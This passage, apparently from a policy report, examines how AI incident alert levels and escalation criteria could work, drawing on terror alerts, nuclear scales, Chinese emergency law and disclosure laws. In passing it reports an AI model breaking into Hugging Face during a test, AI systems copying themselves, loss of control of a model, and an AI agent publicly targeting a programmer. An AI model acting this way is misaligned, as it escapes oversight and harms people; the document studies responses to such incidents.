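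The paper does not take a position on the current level, but its evidence rules out the bottom two, because it reports that all seven indicators have appeared in deployed products as well as in experiments. Which of the higher levels applies depends on how one reads the table. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, which suggests level 1. But the break-in affected another company's real systems, and "measurable harm" is among the signs of level 4. The conditions are joined by semicolons and "and/or," so it is unclear whether meeting one is enough. Incidents also have no time limit, so the level could stay raised indefinitely, as the aviation alert did.

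Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. If so, any preset actions would have to start at level 2 or 3, on weaker evidence, which makes it more important that the early actions impose little burden. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* similarly recommends early-warning indicators "tied to decision points," but does not set out the levels or who would decide what.

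### Sorting incidents one at a time

Another approach is to judge each incident instead of the state of the world. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases.

An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses. The assessor then escalates immediately, even if nobody has been hurt, if AI helped with a weapon of mass destruction, model weights were stolen, or a developer lost control of a model. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify. For other incidents, the assessor looks for related cases with a common cause, scores the harm from 1 to 5, and asks whether several countries are needed to contain the incident and whether permanent damage could cross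 borders. Finally, the assessor asks whether the incident was a near miss that others could learn from.

"Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate. "Alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. The ten cases came out as follows:

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked hackers using Claude for espionage; sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian-linked disinformation planted in AI training data |
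| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin; the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets; a school shooting by a user whose violent chats OpenAI had allegedly flagged but not reported |

Each case was discarded for a different reason. In the ricin case, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The targeting case fell under the military exclusion. In the school shooting, the chat system was a possible way to detect the danger but was not judged to be a cause.

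The ricin result suggests that the questions are in the wrong order. Help with weapons is on the list for immediate escalation, but an assessor reaches that list only after deciding that AI played a part. Early in a plot, investigators may not know whether it did. WHO's rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox at once, whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. An AI version could require an alert whenever a weapons plot might have involved a model, and leave confirming the model's role for later.

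The deepfakes were also hard to score because no single image would have scored above 3, although Grok users were making about 6,700 an hour at the peak. The case qualified when the images were scored together. But Gomez and colleagues put the combined harm at 4 or 5 in one passage, and in another they report that it did not reach 4 in any category on the numerical scale, which has no good description of psychological harm or loss of dignity. They therefore relied partly on judgment to get the answer they wanted from the framework.

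Some harms have no starting point. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alert triggered by the presence of such harm would either stay on forever or never go off. One proposal is to copy banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. If 0.07% were the normal rate, for example, the alarm might sound at 0.1%. Companies would first need to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures for overlapping but different problems.

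A criterion is also useless if the person applying it can't see the relevant facts. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, point out that a developer may know that someone stole its weights but be unable to see the damage that follows. Conversely, intelligence agencies and journalists found the Russian campaign. It produced no signal in any developer's systems, so no company's monitoring could have triggered a shared level.

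Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria would fail. The researchers chose the cases and applied their own rules, and they acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. The exercise is more useful for finding gaps than for measuring accuracy, and it provides little evidence about false alarms, which did much to erode trust in the terror alerts.

"Escalate" is closer to a trigger than any of the IST levels because it calls for a definite step, but it does not specify whom to call or what they must do. A companion paper, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), describes the framework as a common reference point that leaves each country free to choose its response. WHO settled on the same approach in 2013.

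### A cycle of duties from Chinese disaster law

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, start from the opposite end, with actions. Their paper, first released in November 2025, builds on China's Emergency Response Law, which divides emergency management into four phases. In February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Sorted by who would act, their suggestions are:

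| Phase | AI developers | Providers of computing power | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Set safeguards for each capability threshold; share information on threats | None listed | Set up channels for reporting incidents; help develop standard tests |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models; watch for suspicious requests | Look for AI systems copying themselves | Test models; help providers with monitoring |
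| Response and rescue | Fix the fault; restrict or withdraw the model; report | Cut off the hardware | Supply experts who have been vetted in advance |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without blame; revise safety policies; hold drills | Join drills | Join drills |

This is the clearest account of what different organizations would do in the same emergency. Its phases follow an emergency over time but don't grade its severity, so they aren't an alert scale. It also has no rule for when early warning becomes response, which would leave a cloud company to decide for itself when to cut off a paying customer.

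The paper's main recommendation, that Chinese regulators require developers to adopt safety frameworks, is narrower than its table. It would strengthen the first two phases, and the paper compares its aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. The paper's examples of emergency response are much smaller, such as Google's decision in February 2024 to pause Gemini's generation of images of people.

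A guide from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, sorts individual generative AI incidents into four levels by their effect on operations and data, the business losses and the harm to society, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation on TC260 guide to generated artificial intelligence service security emergency response* (2024). The final version, issued in September 2025, also sets out response procedures for each of four phases. Of the AI documents discussed here, the guide comes closest to combining levels with actions. But it is written for companies that provide AI services and grades incidents that have already happened, so it would not be enough by itself to coordinate several countries facing a new threat.

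### Who could declare a shared level

Nobody yet has the authority to set an AI alert level that binds companies and governments in several countries, and neither IST nor Gomez and colleagues name a body that would do it. Chinese regulators can act quickly at home, but they have no authority abroad. In early 2026, they restricted the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies. The bills before the US Congress would create an American regulator, whose authority would also be limited to its own country.

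WHO had a much stronger position in 2009 than an organization issuing AI alerts would have today. The International Health Regulations, a treaty binding 194 states, required it to take expert advice before declaring an international emergency. Even so, the review committee called the lack of enforceable penalties the treaty's most important structural weakness. AI has no comparable treaty, and negotiating one might take years.

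Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that international bodies prepare tools in advance for particular kinds of AI crisis, so that governments can act without a comprehensive treaty. It expects improvising during a crisis to be too slow, but concedes that using the tools would still depend on political will at the time.

The sleeping contracts suggest a way to reduce that dependence. Governments gave WHO's declaration its force by signing contracts that referred to it, and AI organizations could sign contracts that refer to warnings from an agreed body, such as a national AI security institute. A cloud company's contract with a developer could require the company to search for stolen copies of the developer's model within hours of a warning. A hospital system could arrange for emergency software updates after the same warning. This would not require a treaty, and each organization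 could choose duties that suit it.

Such contracts would cover only those who signed them, and a cloud company that refused to sign might attract the customers the others had cut off. To avoid the mistake of 2009, the contracts would also have to base each level on the danger its actions were designed to meet. Otherwise, a body that declared a level because a dangerous ability had become widespread might trigger actions suited to an attack already under way.

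## Who should be told the level

A body that issued warnings to cloud companies and hospitals under contract would also have to decide whether to warn anyone else. Similarly, a company that moves a model to a higher tier can tell only the staff who must act, or it can also tell regulators, other companies and the public.

### The case for a private trigger

People with written instructions for a level can act on it whether or not the public knows it. American bomber crews went on alert in 1969 without learning why, and a security engineer can cut off a server without a public announcement.

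Keeping alarms private also lets a company make them more sensitive. Suppose its monitoring for stolen weights can be set to detect 70% of thefts with two false alarms a year, or 95% with fifty. On-call engineers can check a false alarm every week, but the public would stop listening within months. A company that had to announce every alarm would probably choose the less sensitive setting and miss six times as many thefts.

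Attackers read public warnings too. A thief who learns that a developer is investigating a suspicious download can move the stolen copy and hide the evidence. Shapiro and Cohen accept that a system designed only to prevent terrorist attacks would be secret, so that the police could work covertly.

Finally, declaring a level costs a developer less if the level stays private. In the earlier example, a developer that expected to lose $2 billion in a disaster, and $500 million by delaying its model, had reason to act only if the chance of disaster was above 25%. If publicly announcing the higher tier also lost it $300 million of business, it would have reason to act only if the chance was above 40%.

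Outsiders can't tell whether anyone used a trigger if it is private. If a company says nothing, its model may be harmless, or its managers may have seen an alarming result and carried on.

Private warnings can be as vague as public ones. Along with its color-coded alerts, the Department of Homeland Security sent states and companies advisories that it did not at first publish. The advisory for the May 2003 orange alert listed nuclear plants, dams, gas stations, freight trains, bridges, subways and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. In a survey for the Gilmore Commission, 60% to 80% of state and local organizations wanted more specific information about the type, place and time of the threat.

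### The case for telling the public

Shapiro and Cohen weigh the advantages of secrecy against people's right to know about threats to their safety. That right is stronger when the organization keeping the secret also created the danger, as when an AI developer hides its own product's risk tier. A government that hides a terror alert is withholding information about an attack that someone else planned.

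Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a broader argument about who may decide how much risk is acceptable. They write mainly about military uses of AI and draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the mathematical study of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job is only to measure the risk, and society decides through its institutions how much of it to bear. He considered a society autocratic if it let its experts make that decision.

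Measurement can't settle the question because people value harms differently. In one of the value systems Starr described, one person disabled for a year counts as a greater loss than 365 people disabled for a day each, even though the total number of disabled days is the same. Similarly, no test of a model can show whether a small chance of one enormous attack is worse than a steady rise in ordinary fraud.

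Starr suggested that nuclear power should expose people to a risk of death of at most about 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly what they accept in daily life. If all 340 million or so Americans faced that risk, about 34,000 would die of it every year. Because Starr gave a number, people can argue about whether that is too many deaths, which is much harder to do with a phrase like "significantly help."

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI companies and safety organizations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. Their account of how the United States set its older limits slightly overstates the public's role, because five appointed commissioners adopted the nuclear regulator's safety goals in 1986, after consulting the public. But an appointed commission is much more answerable to voters than a company's safety panel.

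Their argument supports public thresholds more strongly than public announcements each time a model crosses one. A legislature could decide openly how much risk to allow, and inspectors could then check each model in confidence. American bank examiners do something like this. They grade every bank from 1 to 5 and keep the grade secret, partly because a bad grade might start a run, but the law that defines the capital categories is public. But legislators have so far let AI developers set their own thresholds, so publication is one of the few checks that outsiders have.

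That check has already worked to a modest extent. Anthropic publicly disclosed that it had rated Claude Opus 4.7 below a threshold whose wording the model literally met. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, critics could compare the old text with the new. A company that kept its thresholds private could have done both without outsiders noticing.

A public level can also help people protect themselves. In Israel, members of the public have stopped several suicide bombers by noticing odd behavior. Shapiro and Cohen add that people warned before an attack may be more willing to follow surprising instructions afterward, such as staying indoors after a nuclear explosion. If a public level warned that AI had made voice fraud much easier, a bank could start calling customers back before moving their money.

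Rival developers need the information too. Anthropic and OpenAI both have clauses that depend on how competitors behave, and neither can apply them honestly without knowing what tier a rival's model has reached and how the rival protects it.

### When a warning does more good than harm

A simple calculation shows when the help to defenders outweighs the help to attackers. Let L be the loss if an attack hits everyone who is exposed. Let p₀ be the chance of an attack if nobody gives a warning, and p₁ the chance after a public warning. Let s be the share of the loss that people can prevent by acting on the warning in time:

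expected loss if officials stay silent = p₀ × L

expected loss if they warn the public = p₁ × (1 − s) × L

The warning reduces the expected loss when:

s > 1 − p₀ ÷ p₁

Suppose the chance of an attack without a warning is 10%. If the warning raises it to 11%, people need to prevent about 9% of the loss from an attack for the warning to be worthwhile. If the warning raises it to 20%, they need to prevent half of the loss, and at 50% they need to prevent 80%.

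Telling the public that a model has reached a high tier is usually close to the 11% case. A criminal who hears that a model is good at hacking still doesn't have the model, though a thief may learn which weights are worth stealing. Describing an unrepaired software flaw is more like the 50% case, so security researchers normally tell the software's maker first and publish the details once there is a fix. The maker can prevent most of the loss, and attackers learn nothing before then unless someone leaks the details.

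The calculation leaves out the harm panic could cause and the pressure publicity puts on whoever is responsible for fixing the problem. That pressure may be the best reason to publish when they are slow to act.

### Britain, France and Spain

Britain began publishing its terrorism threat levels in August 2006. Before then, officials shared them only with government bodies, the police and companies that ran essential services. They wanted to protect their sources and keep terrorists from learning that the government was watching them. According to Shapiro and Cohen, the policy was to warn the public only if a specific threat emerged "against which they can take action to protect themselves."

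The British government started publishing its national terrorism alert level on August 1, 2006. In *Britain launches new terrorism alert system*, Long (2006) reported for Reuters that analysts saw this as part of an effort by ministers and the intelligence services to appear more accountable.

Officials did not publish everything. UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006) describes two scales. The threat level has five steps, from low to critical, and expresses how likely an attack is. Analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre set it for international terrorism, and ministers learn of the decision afterward. The response level has three steps, and security staff set it separately for particular sites and industries:

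| Threat level, which the public sees | Usual response level | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate | Normal | Routine security |
| Substantial or severe | Heightened | Extra security that a site can sustain |
| Critical | Exceptional | Maximum protection against a specific threat |

The link between the two is deliberately loose. Staff also consider how vulnerable a site is, so a change in the national level may not affect their site, and two sites at "heightened" may take different precautions. Police advice on ProtectUK's *Threat Levels* still tells organizations to keep those precautions private, so that anyone scouting a target can't work out what has changed. It also points them to a list of measures to consider if the level rises to critical, so sites can plan from a common list without revealing what they chose.

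British threat levels also come down. *Threat Levels*, a page from the domestic security service MI5, lists the date of each change. Britain went to critical in August 2006, nine days after it began publishing the level, and again in 2007 and twice in 2017. Each time, analysts lowered the level within two to four days. A public level can evidently fall if the people who set it don't have to win elections, though the looser link to costly measures may also have made it easier to lower.

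Publishing the level helps ordinary people less. MI5 tells them that the levels don't require any specific response, and that knowing the level explains why guards search their bags. This is a small benefit, and the police still have to act on the same information.

France and Spain instead told the public which security plan was in force, according to Shapiro and Cohen, with the actions for each level written down in advance. After the London bombings of July 2005, the French prime minister's office raised its Vigipirate plan to red, and extra gendarmes went to railway stations. Other measures in the plan included replacing garbage bins with plastic bags and adding checks at government buildings. Spain's top level called for more passenger screening and stronger security around essential infrastructure.

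A traveler in Paris could therefore easily see whether the government had done what it announced by checking whether the platform had a metal bin or a plastic bag. Americans who heard "orange" had nothing comparable to look for. Shapiro and Cohen point out that the US government could not copy the French system without major new legislation. A single AI company, however, could announce that it had put its plan for a tier into effect and list most of the measures.

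The French approach gives attackers some of the same information, so France classifies part of its plan. The approach also doesn't guarantee that a level will come down. Spain raised its plan to level 4 of 5 in June 2015 and was still at that level ten years later.

### Two scales for nuclear accidents

The nuclear industry uses one scale to trigger action and another to tell the public what happened. American plants sort emergencies into four classes: notification of unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require each plant to write down in advance which instrument readings and events put it in each class. When a plant first sets these "emergency action levels," state and local authorities must agree to them and the NRC must approve them.

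Operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once the evidence is available, and another 15 to notify state and local governments. They must also tell the NRC within an hour. In a general emergency, operators recommend protective measures, such as evacuation, and local officials decide what to order. People living nearby hear a siren or a broadcast when they need to act.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) runs from 1 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990 to explain the seriousness of events to the public, but the IAEA warns against using it to decide how to respond.

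The evacuation around Fukushima could not have waited for a careful rating of the accident, which took a month. Japan ordered people within 20 kilometers of the plant to leave on March 12, 2011, the day after the earthquake. Its regulators provisionally rated the accident at level 4, then raised it to level 5 on March 18 and to level 7 on April 12, once they had better estimates of how much radiation had escaped.

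AI companies can also take much longer to confirm a suspicion than to judge an alarm. OpenAI expects its staff to judge a security alarm within 30 minutes, but confirming its suspicion about Astra took 25 days. A developer could use a fast internal scale for the people who can stop a job, and publish a slower rating that lets outsiders compare incidents.

Local governments and a regulator approve the point at which a nuclear plant must declare an emergency, but an AI developer chooses its own threshold without such approval.

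### What the law makes AI companies disclose

Three sets of rules now divide information between the public and officials:

| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, since January 2026 | The company's framework, and a report with each new model that summarizes its assessment of catastrophic risk | A summary of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
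| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company's framework | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| The European Union's code of practice, for companies that sign it | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where publishing them helps people assess or reduce the risk | The full framework, a full report by the time the model goes on sale, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

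None of these rules plainly requires a company to tell the public when an unreleased model reaches a tier. In California, the Office of Emergency Services would learn of the danger from the quarterly summary, which is exempt from the state's public records law. Incident reports are also confidential, though the public will get an anonymized summary of them once a year, starting in 2027. OpenAI announced in August that an unreleased model might have Critical abilities, but the law would have let it keep that private.

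The European Union comes closest to having an official public risk level. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models it considers a "systemic risk." But the list has only one category, so readers learn little from it about how dangerous each model is, and the Commission can leave out confidential business information.

California also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or about whether they are following their frameworks. This gives an announced tier some legal weight, at least if the state's attorney general is willing to go to court.

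Companies can remove sensitive passages from what they publish. In California they may do so to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The EU's AI Office receives unredacted documents, unless a national security law requires redactions.

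These are sensible exceptions, since a report that explains how a model could help make a weapon should not include the instructions. But readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains dangerous instructions or an embarrassing test result. Similarly, Shapiro and Cohen could not find out whether the original DHS advisories had told anyone what to do, because officials had redacted them before release.

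An outside reviewer who reads the full text can solve much of this problem. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers of its risk reports receive a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. METR reviewed an early report of this kind in 2025. A reviewer can tell the public whether the missing passages change the conclusion, without revealing what is in them.

The reviewer's independence then matters. Anthropic lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve reviewers, which is better than leaving the choice to managers trying to meet a launch date. But a reviewer who hopes for more work or continued access still has a reason to soften criticism. The EU code normally requires outside evaluators for the riskiest models. California requires companies only to disclose how much they used such evaluators, because legislators removed a requirement for yearly outside audits before passing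 the bill.

### Astra's rating as a public announcement

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a good test of the argument for publishing risk levels, because the company announced its suspected rating weeks before confirming it.

Because OpenAI published the rating, anyone could check the partial pause, and the restart that followed, against the company's framework. If OpenAI had kept the rating private, outsiders would have seen only a new product with some restrictions.

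They could not act on what they found, however, and no regulator had to approve the restart. The announcement exposed OpenAI to criticism, which may have been enough to make it careful that summer, but criticism is a much weaker check than an authority with the power to block a restart.

The benefit to defenders is less clear. They had about four weeks' notice that a model of this kind was coming. But the "Critical" level did not identify which systems the manager of a hospital network should repair, and the warning would have helped that manager only if it led someone to speed up overdue updates. The testers and government agencies that OpenAI invited to examine the model were best placed to use the warning.

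OpenAI gave attackers very little, since a criminal who read the announcement could not simply log in and use the strongest hacking abilities.

A public rating can also serve as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), each was trying to convince investors that its business was growing while assuring governments that its models were safe. Describing a model as "too powerful to release in full" can please both groups. OpenAI did not necessarily exaggerate, and its test results were strong. But developers may sometimes have reasons to boast of a high tier as well as reasons to hide one, and readers have to allow for both.

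### A warning that named no algorithm

The cryptography announcements of December 2026 were, at first, much closer to the British system before 2006. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when."

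The public heard about it on December 2 from two government notices that seemed to disagree. The National Security Agency, which breaks codes and protects government networks, wrote of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (NSA, 2026). The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (2026), which the agency issued with the White House cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reported no "immediate and widespread threat."

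The two notices can both be right. The NSA was addressing the people who run classified and military networks, who have to protect some secrets for decades. It warned them that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. It told them to list where they use vulnerable encryption, to start with hardware that is hard to update, and to buy equipment that meets the newer post-quantum cryptography standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. The NSA's notice is a fairly good trigger because it has a defined audience and a list of steps.

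In the joint statement, officials told everyone else that there was no need to panic. But they published both notices on the same day, and Reuters reported that it could not immediately reconcile them. Like the terror alert colors, which combined probability with severity, the notices did not explain that a threat could be serious without being urgent.

Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography, a type of encryption, to prove who owns a coin. Bitcoin's price closed near $59,600 on December 1, the day before the notices. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, reported a drop of over 10% on December 3, to less than $51,000. By December 5, the price was around $43,300.

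Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement only after the price had fallen, so it can't have caused the fall. It produced a short recovery. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the price rose to almost $44,700 within three minutes and was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon. The companies had described the weaknesses as no immediate threat but had not named the affected algorithms, so Bitcoin owners still didn't know whether Bitcoin used one of them.

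It is unclear how much of the fall the government's warning caused. Bitcoin had already lost much of its value since the year before. Rumors were also circulating that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a famous problem with implications for encryption. On November 30, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the newer standards, which outside cryptographers judged impractical. Investors who heard about the attack and the secret findings in the same week could easily have confused the two.

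Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues for telling people more. As he understood it, those who knew the details of the cryptographic findings had sworn to keep them secret, and most academic cryptographers stayed quiet. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement late on December 3 that named no algorithms. Without facts, people relied on hints. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised assuming that both main types of web encryption were affected. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken," in the cryptographers' technical sense. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of the other main type.

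Soghoian's main worry is that organizations will replace their encryption in a panic. A hurried replacement costs more and can take important systems offline. An operator who knew which algorithm was weak could fix the exposed systems first and take more care over the rest.

The companies had a reasonable argument for silence. Few operators could protect themselves within weeks, because replacing encryption takes a long time, and naming the algorithm would show attackers where to look. In the calculation above, s was small and p₁ might have been much larger than p₀. Anthropic and OpenAI also noted that laboratories outside the United States do such research.

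However, the NSA's instructions already gave clues to the secret. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the listed methods and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. Strategic Air Command had a similar problem in 1973, when it could not hide its alert from people who lived near its bases. If Valsorda's guess is right, capable attackers can make it too, and keeping the name secret now mostly inconveniences defenders, though the secrecy still does some good if he is wrong.

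Telling the government first also has a drawback that telling a software maker doesn't, because the NSA exploits flaws in encryption as well as repairing them. Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about these weaknesses and kept quiet in order to use them, though he has no evidence that it did. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics itself. A developer that wants defenders to benefit should therefore also tell an agency or outside group whose only job is defense.

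Officials could have avoided much of the confusion, without naming the algorithm, by issuing one notice. It could have given the seriousness and the urgency separately, told ordinary people that they didn't need to do anything, and given companies a date by which to finish replacing their encryption. A US official did offer plain reassurance three days later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes the official as saying, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

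The most useful detail in the companies' statement was that both had moved up their own switch to the newer standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other operators can't see the evidence, but they can see that the two companies that know the most about it decided to hurry.

### What each audience needs to know

The right message depends on what its readers can do. Staff and operators should normally hear before the public, because they can reduce the harm in the meantime. But advance notice can be worth a lot of money, as the fall in Bitcoin's price suggests, so whoever gives it should tell few people and bar them from trading on it.

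| Audience | What it can do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who carry out preset actions | Stop a job, lock down servers, hold back a release | The level, within minutes, and their own instructions |
| Outside reviewers | Judge the rating and the safeguards, and publish an opinion | The full report and test results, without redactions that affect the conclusion |
| Regulators and security agencies | Inspect, block a release where the law allows it, warn others | The level and the evidence, including for unreleased models, and any serious incident |
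| Operators of hospitals, banks and networks | Repair or replace systems, add checks | Which systems are exposed, what to do and by when |
| Rival developers | Match safeguards, keep promises that depend on what others do | The level, and the safeguards in enough detail to compare |
| Investors and customers | Sell shares, change suppliers | The same as the public, at the same time |
| The public | Follow instructions, complain, vote | The thresholds and promised actions in advance, the level once a model reaches it, whether they need to do anything, and the reason for any secrecy |
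| Attackers | Change targets, hurry, search for the flaw | Nothing, although they will read whatever the public reads |
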